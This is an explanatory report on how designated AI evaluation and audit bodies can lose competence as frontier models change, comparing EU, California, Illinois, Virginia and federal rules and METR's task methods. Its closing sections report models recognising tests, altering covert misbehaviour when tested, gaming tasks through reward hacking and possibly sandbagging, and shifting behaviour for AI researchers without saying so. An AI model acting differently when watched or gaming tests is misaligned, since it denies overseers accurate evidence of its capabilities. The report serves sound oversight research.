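# Keeping designated AI evaluation bodies competent as frontier models change

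## What is a designated AI evaluation body, and how can it lose its competence?

An AI evaluation body is an organisation, separate from AI developers, that tests their models or audits their safety practices. Designation is a public authority's formal decision that a named body may do a defined kind of assessment. The authority bases this decision on a finding that the body was competent when assessed, with suitable staff, methods and equipment. Staff leave, work runs out, and developers release new models every few months, so a body may lose its competence while it is still designated. Authorities that oversee laboratories, product certifiers and testers of medical devices have faced the same problem for much longer and have rules for it.

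### Frontier models and the people who assess them

Most of the concern is with "frontier" models, the most capable ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it is at most a year behind the best models on a wide range of benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. The models that meet this definition change over time. If an authority designates a body to assess "frontier models", two years later the term will cover systems that nobody had built when the authority made the designation.

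An evaluation body's work falls roughly into capability tests, safeguard tests and audits. Capability tests measure what a model can do, especially where it could do harm. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in 2024 by the British government's AI Security Institute, is a good short account of how to run them. The simplest are sets of questions in a field such as chemistry, and a language model grades the answers against a marking scheme written by experts. Agent tests are harder to build, because evaluators give the model software tools and a task with many steps, such as finding a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. Specialists also probe the model by hand, which is called red teaming. In "uplift" studies, people attempt a task with and without AI help so that evaluators can measure the difference. The institute estimated that a light automated round takes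 one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting, and that the deepest kind takes several weeks.

The result of a capability test depends heavily on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and extra training that evaluators use to bring out the most a model can do. The AI Security Institute wrote that it still had "a long way to go" before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a determined user might. An evaluation body that lacks competence in elicitation may not notice, because the low scores it produces look just like evidence that the model is weak.

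Safeguard tests examine the protections around a model, for example by checking whether it still refuses to help with a cyberattack when a skilled person tries to trick it. Audits examine the company behind the model. Brundage and colleagues describe an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets the relevant standards. An auditor might check who inside the company can copy a model, or how managers decided that it was ready for release. This work requires interviewing and reading records as much as engineering, so a body can be good at audits and poor at capability tests, or the reverse. A finding of competence therefore has to come with a scope, which lists the tasks, methods or products it covers.

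The developer makes the model, the evaluation body assesses it, and an authority, an accreditation body or both judge the evaluation body. In AI, this top level of oversight is very new. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues were still calling for an accreditation programme for auditors and an "auditor of auditors" with the power to revoke accreditation. California has since passed a law (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) under which a state agency will designate "independent verification organizations". Other industries already have all three levels, even for simple products.

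### Testing, certification, accreditation and designation

Suppose a company wants to sell a new bicycle helmet in the European Union. A laboratory tests the helmet by striking it, pulling the straps and recording the measurements. In *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Carnahan and Phelps (2018) stress that testing produces information but no formal statement that the product meets its requirements.

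That statement is called certification, which ISO's *Conformity assessment* defines as written assurance from an independent body that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. For example, BSI (2019), a British certifier, certified a helmet called the HK ONE against EN 1078, the European standard for cycle helmets. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/425 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), which governs protective equipment, requires equipment in the helmet's risk category to undergo an "EU type-examination" before it goes on sale. The Belgian economics ministry, FPS Economy, tells traders that the CE marking on a bicycle helmet is a sign that the helmet has passed this examination.

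Accreditation is a judgement about the certifier, not the helmet. A national accreditation body examines whether the certifier has the people, procedures and equipment for the tasks it wants to take on, and attests to this if it does.

Designation is the government act that follows. The national authority notifies the European Commission and the other member states that it has authorised the certifier, specifying the tasks and kinds of equipment covered. If nobody objects within two weeks, the certifier may start work as a "notified body", which the European Commission's *Notified bodies* describes as an organisation designated by an EU country to assess products before they reach the market. The Commission then lists it publicly with a number and its permitted activities. A certifier without an accreditation certificate can also be designated on documentary evidence, but the period for objections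 is then two months. Accreditation is therefore evidence of competence, while designation is permission to work as a notified body, and a certifier can have one without the other.

People use "accreditation" loosely, which causes confusion. PUBLIC's *Ofcom Tech Accreditation Landscape* (2023), a study for the British communications regulator, found the word used both for checking a product against criteria and for checking the competence and impartiality of the assessor. The international vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 17000, uses it only in the second sense.

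Behind the chain stand four standards that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish jointly:

- ISO/IEC 17025 sets requirements for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories.
- ISO/IEC 17065 does the same for bodies that certify products, processes and services.
- ISO/IEC 17043 applies to organisers of proficiency tests, exercises in which laboratories analyse items whose right answers the organiser knows or can establish.
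- ISO/IEC 17011 applies to the accreditation bodies themselves.

None of the four is about AI, and governments tend to add their own requirements to them. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which recognises private laboratories to check the safety of workplace products. It requires these laboratories to comply with ISO/IEC 17025, ISO/IEC 17065 and its own policies, and it continues to audit them after recognition. Accreditation bodies declare their own compliance with ISO/IEC 17011, and staff from similar bodies in other countries inspect them. Since January 2026, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026) has combined the work of the two older international accreditation associations, and it runs an arrangement for the mutual recognition of results.

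The comparison with AI holds well for testing but rather badly for certification. A helmet certifier works against a written standard with a method and a pass mark. In 2024 the AI Security Institute thought the science was too young for evaluations to certify that a system is safe, and Brundage and colleagues say auditing is useful only if there is a meaningful set of safety and security standards. When a standard gives little detail, more depends on the evaluator's judgement about which tests to run and how much effort to put into them, and it is harder for whoever oversees the evaluator to define competence.

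### Dormancy, skill decay and scope drift

A body is dormant when it keeps its designation, or part of its scope, but no longer does the work. For example, a body might be designated for both cyberattack and biological-weapons testing, but for two years its clients ask only for the cyber tests. The biology entry is still on the public list, and a developer who needs that test may choose the body because of it.

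Skill decay is the loss of ability itself, either through disuse or because the people who had it leave. For example, if the two engineers who built a body's elicitation tools leave to join a developer, their former colleagues can still run the software and produce a score. But when a new model scores badly, they can no longer tell whether the model is weak or the set-up is faulty.

Scope drift is a growing gap between the work an evaluation body was assessed on and the work it now does. For example, an accreditation body might have watched the staff test a chatbot with lists of questions. Three years later, the same staff might be testing agents that operate a computer for hours without supervision, under the same entry in their scope of accreditation.

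Dormancy, drift and skill decay often occur together, since a dormant body is likely to lose skills, but they are separate faults. A count of completed jobs reveals dormancy, and comparing recent reports with the wording of the scope reveals drift. Skill decay may leave no trace in the paperwork, and the surest way to find it is to have the body do some work and check whether the answer is right. These faults do not always mean that the body has become incompetent. The staff of a dormant body may have kept in practice elsewhere, and a body that has drifted may be excellent at its new work, although nobody has grounds for saying so any longer.

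### When the body changes, and when the models do

All of the faults above can start inside the body, with a resignation, a lack of orders, or a decision to take on an unfamiliar kind of job. The European Union's regulation on protective equipment guards against this by requiring a notified body to have suitably trained and experienced staff "at all times", for each procedure and each kind of equipment on its notification.

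An evaluation body can also lose competence by keeping the same tests while models improve. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, rates the difficulty of a task by how long people need for it. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind its original measure mostly took human contractors eight hours or less, and METR had to build new ones as capabilities advanced. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that public models were improving rapidly in the abilities that matter for AI research and development. The report's full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". If an evaluation body had kept the old tasks, they would by then have been too easy, even with the same staff working just as carefully. Once a model solves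 nearly everything in a test, the score cannot distinguish it from a much stronger model.

METR did a lot of new work to keep up. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, notes that the update added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. METR also asked models to design new evaluations, but its staff judged none of the results useful. For now, then, an evaluation body needs people who can renew its tests, because it cannot rely on models to do so.

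An evaluation can become outdated even if the model has not changed. The AI Security Institute's reasons for retesting a system include outside developments, such as a better framework for running agents or a new way around safeguards, which can let an old model do more than its evaluators reported. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. A competent body can update its findings by repeating the evaluation. The problem is more serious when a body repeats the evaluation with methods that no longer bring out what the model can do.

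Frontier models change unusually fast compared with products such as helmets. In 2019, BSI was certifying helmets against the 2012 edition of EN 1078, with an amendment. A body in a field like that can probably stay competent without changing. The European regulation does allow for some change, because it requires notified bodies to take part in standardisation work or keep their assessors informed of it. This helps when a committee has already written down what changed, but evaluators of frontier models may be the first to discover a change.

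### The means of keeping a body competent

Surveillance means the checks on a body between full assessments, such as visits, file reviews and watching its staff at work. Certifiers use the same word for their own checks on products they have already certified. Re-assessment is a full new examination of whether the body still meets the conditions of its designation, and ISO/IEC 17011 limits how long an accreditation body may wait before doing one. Proficiency tests measure a body's results instead of examining its arrangements. For example, an organiser might give several evaluation bodies a model with a deliberately planted flaw and see which of them find it.

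If a body fails a check, the authority can suspend or withdraw its designation, in whole or in part. The regulation on protective equipment also lets the national authority restrict the designation, and requires it to choose among these measures according to how serious the failure is. If the authority does not act, the Commission must investigate any doubts it learns of about a body's competence, and it can require the member state to correct the problem.

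A visit or a file review works well when the body has changed, because the assessors can compare what they see with the record from the time of designation. When the models have changed, this comparison can mislead, because the staff, procedures and equipment still match the record even if they are no longer adequate. To notice the problem, the assessors need to know what a good evaluation of this year's models looks like, so they have to keep their own knowledge up to date.

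A review by PUBLIC gives some reason to doubt that existing schemes manage this. It covered eleven schemes in five sectors and found that most require periodic renewal, often every year, but that mature schemes do not always suit new technology, even within the same industry. Schemes that rely on outside assessors adapted less easily because of the number of parties involved and the specific rules they follow. The review was seven weeks of desk research, so it can show that renewal is common but provides little evidence on whether renewal keeps anyone competent.

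Anyone choosing among these instruments for AI therefore first needs to know how much of an evaluator's knowledge carries over from one generation of models to the next, and how fast unused skills fade. They also need to know whether success in a proficiency test predicts good ordinary work, when the body does not know that anyone is checking. Finally, they need to know how often authorities have re-examined bodies in practice, and whether those authorities have withdrawn designations when the evidence called for it.

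## What do current laws and schemes require of designated AI evaluators?

Lawmakers have so far written much more about how an AI evaluator gets its status than about how it stays competent. California has the most developed American scheme, though a state agency still has to write most of the detail. Illinois requires developers to hire auditors of their own choosing. The European Union has the fullest rules on continuing competence, but they apply to bodies that assess products such as biometric systems, and frontier models fall under a separate procedure. The comparison below covers who grants each status, what an evaluator must show to get and keep it, and how the evaluator can lose it.

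### California's verification organisations

California's governor signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records final votes of 67 to 6 in the Assembly and 39 to 0 in the Senate. The Government Operations Agency will designate "independent verification organizations". It has until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements, the criteria for designation, and the procedures for suspending or ending a designation.

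Under the enacted text, which GovBuddy reproduces, an applicant for designation must submit its qualifications, the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use, and any documents the agency needs to check the application. The agency must consider at least whether the applicant can assess risks and identify the metrics behind its assessment, whether it has staff with enough technical expertise, how it manages conflicts of interest, and whether it is independent of the company it assesses. The applicant may accept payment from that company at market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result.

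An applicant can meet the staffing criterion by "employing or otherwise engaging" experts, which seems to allow contractors. This would help a small organisation that needs a virologist for two months a year, but the organisation could lose part of its competence when a contract ends.

The organisation must send a report to the agency and the Legislature every year, starting no sooner than twelve months after designation. The report must summarise its standards and methods, describe changes in governance or funding that affect its independence, and update the information in its application. An organisation that lost its specialists would presumably have to disclose this, because its application included its qualifications. But the law does not require it to report how many assessments it carried out, in which fields, or whether any turned out to be wrong. The law also does not specify what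 the agency should do with the report. An organisation that has used the same benchmarks for three years could truthfully report no changes, even though this should be a warning sign in an evaluator of frontier models.

The procedures for suspension and termination must take six matters into account:

- failures to adhere to appropriate standards
- material misrepresentations in the application, audit reports or required disclosures
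- conflicts of interest that impair independence
- failure to maintain adequate documentation
- conduct that reasonably calls into question the organisation's integrity, objectivity or competence
- lapses in cybersecurity

Most of these are forms of misconduct. The list mentions competence only in connection with "conduct", so it is unclear whether the agency could act against an organisation that has behaved honestly but has lost the people who knew how to test agents. The agency might have to wait until the organisation accepted a job it could not do. Failure to follow appropriate standards is also on the list, so the agency could avoid this problem by adopting a standard that requires up-to-date methods.

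SB 813 requires the agency to review its criteria regularly and to revise them, as appropriate, for technological developments, changes in state law, industry standards and emerging best practices. It sets no interval for these reviews and, more importantly, does not require the agency to judge existing organisations against the new criteria. If the agency decided in 2030 that applicants must be able to test agents that work unsupervised for a week, an organisation it designated in 2028 could keep its designation without showing that it can do this.

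The statute sets no fixed term for a designation, no proficiency test and no minimum amount of work. It lets an organisation register with the agency without conducting audits of compliance with state law. Developers have no duty to hire a registered organisation, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes the framework as voluntary. Demand may therefore be low, which is how bodies become dormant. The law does give developers one incentive, because if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit of that system under a recognised standard is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence.

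According to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of the bill would have created a state commission to write both minimum compliance standards and advanced safety standards for AI. BSA, a trade association for software companies, welcomed amendments of 24 August that removed the commission and these standards, but argued that even the remaining framework was premature. BSA has an interest in the outcome because the auditors would examine the industry it represents. Its objection still has some force, since the amendments left the agency to judge evaluators without a state standard for their work. On the other hand, audits in Illinois are due to begin on the day of California's deadline, whether or not either state can identify competent auditors by then.

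The six matters and the entry criteria are minimums, so the agency could still add an expiry date or a practical test to the scheme. It must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

### California's register of auditors

A second California law, AB 1405, requires some AI auditors to register. The Government Operations Agency must open a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines this as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems necessary for an AI system to comply with state law. A firm that only measures what models can do, without checking legal compliance, could probably operate without registering.

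To register under AB 1405, an auditor must name the California laws under which it works, list any relevant accreditations, describe its services in up to 500 words and submit a standard operating procedure. The procedure must refer to the standards the auditor applies and explain the basis for any claims the auditor makes about the accuracy, reliability or validity of its methods. AB 1405 does not require the agency to check whether the methods work, and the registry must carry a notice that registration is not a recommendation or endorsement by the state.

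The stricter rule applies later, each time the auditor takes on a job. The people it assigns to an audit must together have the knowledge, skills and abilities to do it competently, including any specialised expertise the subject needs. This is the nearest thing to a continuing-competence rule in the three states' laws. On paper, it deals quite well with scope drift and the loss of staff. If a firm's cybersecurity specialists resign, the firm breaks the law as soon as it starts a cybersecurity audit without replacing them. But the firm decides for itself whether its team is good enough, and nobody else has to check.

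Registered auditors must also tell the agency within 90 days about any change that makes its published information materially inaccurate or incomplete. They must follow widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist, and every audit report must describe the audit's limitations, including gaps in evidence or access. They pay an annual fee, but AB 1405 does not link it to any new examination, so a firm that had done no audits for five years could stay on the register by paying.

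The agency may remove an auditor for violating the law, after giving written notice and a reasonable chance to correct or contest the problem. But it can investigate only if someone reports a violation, and a developer that has just received an easy audit from a weak firm has little reason to complain. The firm's own employees are a better source, since they know who has left and which tests nobody understands any more. AB 1405 forbids auditors to stop employees from reporting or to punish them for it. The law treats licensed accountants as meeting its rules on independence and competence if they comply with their own professional standards, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates their violations.

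AB 1405 also lets the agency make regulations and adopt further professional standards, including standards of competence. These powers give California a clearer route to a proficiency test or a minimum-activity rule than anything in SB 813. However, such requirements would apply to registered auditors, who need not be designated verification organisations.

### Illinois and Virginia

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, places the audit duty on developers. It made Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Skadden. From 1 January 2028, companies with annual revenues above $500 million that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations must hire a third party every year to check their compliance with the law's main section.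 That section requires reports on new models and a published plan for managing catastrophic risks.

No state authority designates auditors under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. An auditor must have "demonstrated competence to perform the audit", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, although the developer may pay for the audit. Because the experience requirement refers to past staffing, a firm that employed such experts last year but has none today could still argue that it has the experience, although it would have trouble showing that it is competent to do the audit.

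The developer must retain an auditor every year, so it can check each year whether its auditor is still competent. But it may not want to, because a competent auditor is more likely to find problems, and the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. It must also send the redacted report to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General.

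The reports may turn out to be the most useful check Illinois has. Each one must list the people who took part, describe the method and the information they reviewed, and include the lead auditor's signature. A reader with several years of reports could see whether a firm's experts had left, or whether its method had stayed the same while the developer's models changed. The law allows redactions for trade secrets and security, which could undermine this comparison.

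Illinois has no register of auditors from which it could remove a bad one. A developer that fails to get an audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. If a firm did the audit badly, the Attorney General could perhaps argue that the developer had not obtained the audit the law requires, but the firm could still take on other clients.

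Virginia has not yet created any duties for evaluators. Virginia Public Access Project's *HB797* (2026) describes a bill that originally would have had the Virginia Information Technologies Agency license verification organisations. Legislators replaced the licence with a study. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) requires the commission to report by 1 November 2026 on whether a framework for these organisations is feasible, considering available measures of risk, other states' practices and cost, among other things. If the commission recommends a framework, it must also assess whether licensing could work and which agency could run a licensing scheme.

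The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* forecasts a Virginia licensing bill in early 2027 if the study goes as intended. The forecast is hopeful, since the coalition campaigns for such laws and contributed to the Illinois and California bills. Virginia could at least write its rules after seeing what California and Illinois left out.

### The White House Accord and the federal draft

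The White House Accord on Super Intelligence will put outside auditors to work before any of the state laws does. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary deal on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord originally had no deadlines, but in early December the six companies agreed with the administration's AI task force to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By the same day, each company must also form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027.

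The companies have set no deadline for the audits and can choose any auditors they like. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the Accord calls for independent assessments without defining who is qualified to carry them out, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, and would gain from a rule that favoured accredited firms, but the Accord does leave these points undefined. It also gives auditors no status that they could lose, so a company's only remedy for a poor auditor is to hire another.

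Desai recommends minimum qualifications for assessors and independent review of their work. She also welcomes a new service from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants and the company AIUC. The service combines an established type of audit with technical tests of AI agents, which are repeated every quarter. Quarterly retesting is a sensible response to fast change in the product, but it doesn't ensure that the tester stays competent, because the tester could keep repeating an outdated test.

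A proposal in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would go further than the Accord. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft on 4 June 2026 and asked for comments before formal introduction (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, would license verification organisations, and every large frontier developer would have to retain at least one.

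Accounts of what these organisations would do differ slightly. Cybersecurity Dive describes audits of compliance with the draft's transparency requirements. An FAQ from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the draft's other lead sponsor, describes "ongoing assessments" of whether a developer's safety framework reduces catastrophic risks to an acceptable level, in areas such as biosecurity and loss of control. Auditors could check compliance with transparency requirements, but assessing whether a framework reduces risk enough would require technical specialists with current knowledge.

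The FAQ argues that private organisations are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator" and can draw on the same innovation as the AI companies. That may be true of the best ones, but CAISI would still have to decide who deserves a licence, and the faster the organisations changed their methods, the harder it would be for CAISI to judge them. They would at least be less likely to go dormant than under California's voluntary scheme, because their work would be compulsory and continuing. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported that many observers thought the draft unlikely to get out of committee or through the House.

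### Two kinds of evaluator under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires notified bodies to assess some "high-risk" AI systems. High-risk systems are those in regulated products, such as medical devices, or in sensitive uses, such as recruitment and biometric identification. Many providers may assess their own systems. A notified body is needed mainly where product law already requires one, or where the provider of a biometric system has not fully applied the European standards.

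Articles 28 to 39 of the EU AI Act largely follow the rules for bicycle helmets, in that a national authority designates each body. The designation specifies which types of AI system the body is competent to assess, and the body must apply again to extend it. The body must also update its documents whenever something relevant changes, so that the authority can check that it still qualifies.

The Act requires a notified body to have enough technical and scientific staff permanently available, with knowledge of the relevant types of AI system and of data and computing. The body must also know enough to evaluate its subcontractors' work. These requirements are considerably stricter than those in the American laws. A California organisation could perhaps satisfy SB 813 by hiring outside experts for each job, but a notified body that did this would still need its own staff who could judge the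 experts' work.

A national authority that has sufficient reason to think a body no longer meets the requirements must investigate without delay. If it confirms the problem, it has the same choice of measures as for protective equipment, so a body can lose its designation for loss of competence alone, without any misconduct. If the member state does not correct the problem, the Commission can itself suspend or withdraw the designation, which is a stronger power than it has over certifiers of protective equipment.

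The AI Act does not prescribe proficiency tests or a minimum amount of work and, unlike the EU's medical device rules, sets no fixed interval for a complete re-assessment. A body that relies on accreditation must still be re-assessed on the accreditation body's own cycle, but evidence that an unaccredited body is competent depends more on how closely the national authority monitors it.

None of this applies to general-purpose models as such. Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate these models itself if a developer's information is not enough to establish compliance, or to investigate systemic risks. It may appoint independent experts to do the work, including members of the Act's scientific panel. The Commission selects panel members for "up-to-date" expertise in AI, and the experts it appoints for an evaluation must be competent, independent of AI providers, and able to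 work diligently, accurately and objectively.

When the Commission appoints an expert for one evaluation, the expert does not receive a lasting designation that could remain in force after their competence is out of date. The Commission can choose someone who understands the current models each time, but it needs staff who can recognise that expertise. A series of separate appointments also does not guarantee the steady work needed to keep a team together and maintain its tools.

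### Schemes outside these laws

Some governments and professional bodies are working on the competence of evaluators without first requiring developers to hire evaluators. Singapore has an AI Tester Accreditation Programme. CREST, an international membership body, accredits companies for penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into computer systems) and also has a standard for AI testing.

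By contrast, in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology saw professional certification of individuals as a promising way to raise quality. It planned a group of interested organisations that would prepare for certification by developing a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework. Certifying people helps when staff move often, because experts who leave an evaluation body take their certificates with them, and the body cannot go on presenting their expertise as its own. But a good capability test also depends on shared software, computing equipment and colleagues who check the results, and a personal certificate is not evidence that the body has these.

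The table compares the enacted laws and the Accord. Virginia's law is missing because it only orders a study.

| Instrument | Entry | Misconduct | Continuing competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | State designation; the agency must write criteria by 2028 | Most of the six matters for suspension or termination | Annual self-report; no fixed term, proficiency test or minimum activity |
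| California AB 1405 | Compulsory registration from 2029, based on disclosure | Investigation after a complaint; possible removal | Team must be competent for each audit; no routine check |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer chooses an auditor with "demonstrated competence" | Ban on financial interests; penalties fall on the developer | Developer must retain an auditor every year; no state check of the auditor |
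| White House Accord | Developer chooses; no definition of a qualified auditor | No rules on conflicts of interest | None |
| EU AI Act, notified bodies | National designation for specified types of system | Restriction, suspension or withdrawal | Permanent expert staff, updated documents and monitoring; loss of competence is a ground for withdrawal |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 experts | Commission appoints experts for an evaluation | Experts must be independent of AI providers | Commission can choose experts afresh for each evaluation |

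## Which parts of an evaluator's knowledge go out of date when models change?

A new generation of models can make some of an evaluator's knowledge useless within months and leave the rest intact, but the laws described so far mostly treat competence as a single thing that a body has or lacks. Nobody seems to have measured how long each part of this knowledge lasts, so the lifetimes in the table are rough estimates based on events in 2025 and 2026.

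| Part of competence | What new models do to it | Rough lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Test tasks | Models solve nearly all of them, or recognise them as tests | Months |
| Elicitation methods | A set-up that suited the last model may hold back the next | One model release |
| Human baselines | Old timings stay correct, but harder tasks need new ones | As long as the task is useful |
| Test infrastructure and containment | Stronger models get through gaps that did not matter before | A few years for software; containment needs a new check for each model |
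| Subject expertise, such as cybersecurity or biology | Very little, although the subject itself moves on | Years |
| Statistics | Very little | Decades |
| Audit procedure | Some of the questions change | Years |

### Test tasks and human baselines

METR publishes its changes of method, so its tests offer the clearest record of how tasks go out of date. Its main measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results, which can be written as:

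p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>b</sup>)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the value of t at which p is one half. It measures the difficulty of tasks the model can do, not how long it can work alone. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

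The fit no longer gives a precise estimate of the horizon, h, once a model solves nearly every task, because a huge value of h then matches the results about as well as a moderately large one. This was already happening in 2025, when Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of just under five hours on METR's original 170 tasks, with a confidence interval that extended up to 21 hours.

In January, METR (2026) released a larger set of 228 tasks, including 31 that take people eight hours or longer, up from 14. It also removed 15 old tasks and revised 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was wrong or a model could easily score well without doing the work (reward hacking). The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell to about 12 hours. But METR noted at the time that the newest models failed relatively few of the tasks. In May, when it added an early version of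 Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The larger set had therefore stopped separating the strongest models after little more than three months.

METR changed its tasks again for the November update by Kinniment and colleagues. Newsroom America reports that the update found some capabilities were still improving exponentially. In January, METR had estimated that horizons were doubling every 131 days among models released since 2023. At that rate, horizons grow about sevenfold in a year, and many schemes renew a body's status annually.

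Longer tasks solve only part of the problem. Developers can train models most easily on work that a computer can check, such as code and mathematics, and nobody knows how far the gains from this training carry over to work that needs judgement. So METR added tasks whose answers a computer can't check. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people on one of these tasks, which was to score philosophical arguments. An evaluation body that needed only a scoring program for its older tests needs people who can judge the answers if it uses tasks like this.

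The human baselines, the times people took to complete the tasks, go out of date differently. If a task took an engineer six hours in 2024, that measurement is still correct, but it is of little use once every new model can do the task. Measuring a longer task to replace it costs more, because a single attempt at a 24-hour task takes a professional three working days, and some attempts fail. In January, METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the others.

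These gaps affect the results. In a March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry estimated that correcting for noise in the human times could cut the best models' horizons by about 30%, with a plausible range of 0 to 60%. ErnestScribbler, a blogger outside METR, found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) that counting people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28 to 47%. Because the two corrections point in opposite directions, it is unclear whether the published figures are too high or too low.

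### Elicitation

METR starts each evaluation by trying the new model on a small set of practice tasks. Its staff choose a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its work, and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. They then run the main tasks, look for reward hacking and check that the model had a large enough text budget. The process takes at least one to two weeks. METR does not complete it for every release, and by August 2026 it had not published time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

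METR measured the effect of the scaffold when it replaced Vivaria, software it had written in 2023, with Inspect, an open-source framework from the AI Security Institute. It ran five models on the same tasks with both. GPT-4o's time horizon was 9.2 minutes with Vivaria and 6.0 with Inspect, and o3's was 94 minutes with Vivaria and 78 with Inspect. When METR compared scores task by task, both models did significantly better with Vivaria, and METR could not explain why. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a longer horizon with Inspect, 164 minutes compared with 122, although this may be chance.

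The effect was smaller for o3, which scored almost the same with Vivaria and Inspect on the enlarged task set. But an evaluation body that tested GPT-4o only with Inspect would have reported a horizon about a third lower than with Vivaria. Evaluators have to repeat the comparison for new models because the best scaffold for one model may not be the best for another.

### Models that recognise tests

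A task can also stop being useful because models can tell it is a test. Fortune (2025) reported in October that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown awareness of being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated assessment, especially when the scenario was strange. Anthropic concluded that it needed more realistic scenarios.

Recognising a test matters if it changes what the model does, and there is some experimental evidence that it can. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a speaker from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, described experiments that edited models' written reasoning. Covert misbehaviour increased when the researchers removed passages about being tested and decreased when they inserted such passages.

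For a while, evaluators could look for these passages. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes how, in the summer of 2025, an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR decide that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. This technique depends on models writing down what they have noticed, which many newer models rarely do.

The best evidence for this comes from an August 2026 study for the research organisation Transluce, in which Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues tested whether models behave differently depending on who appears to be asking. They invented or collected details for 280 users in four equal groups: well-known people in AI, unknown people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields and ordinary Americans. They placed each user's name, email address and occupation where Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, would normally show them to the model.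 They then gave Claude four kinds of task unrelated to the user's identity: predicting its own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimating its chance of solving hard problems, grading answers and responding to borderline harmful requests.

On average, the differences were small but statistically clear. With well-known AI figures, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had predicted and 1.5 points less confident of solving the hard problems. It also graded answers 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. Some individuals had a much larger effect. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence in its own behaviour fell by 5 points, and it treated her borderline requests as suspicious 7.3 percentage points less often. AI safety researchers made up 23 of the 280 users but eight of the ten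 with the largest overall effect.

The researchers then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. Her name lowered confidence in 22 of them, significantly in 16. Older models often mentioned the user's identity in their reasoning, GLM-4.6 in 64% of cases and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30%. The latest GPT and Claude models did so in less than 3% of cases, yet their behaviour still changed. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception among recent models, at 63%.

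Shifts of one or two points would rarely change an evaluator's verdict, and Zhong and colleagues did not find the behaviour obviously harmful in the situations they tested. The loss of visible reasoning is more serious. An evaluation body still using 2025 methods would find almost nothing in these models and might conclude that they had not noticed anything. To detect the effect, it would have to run the same test under different identities and compare the results. It might also want to check which names and email addresses its staff use.

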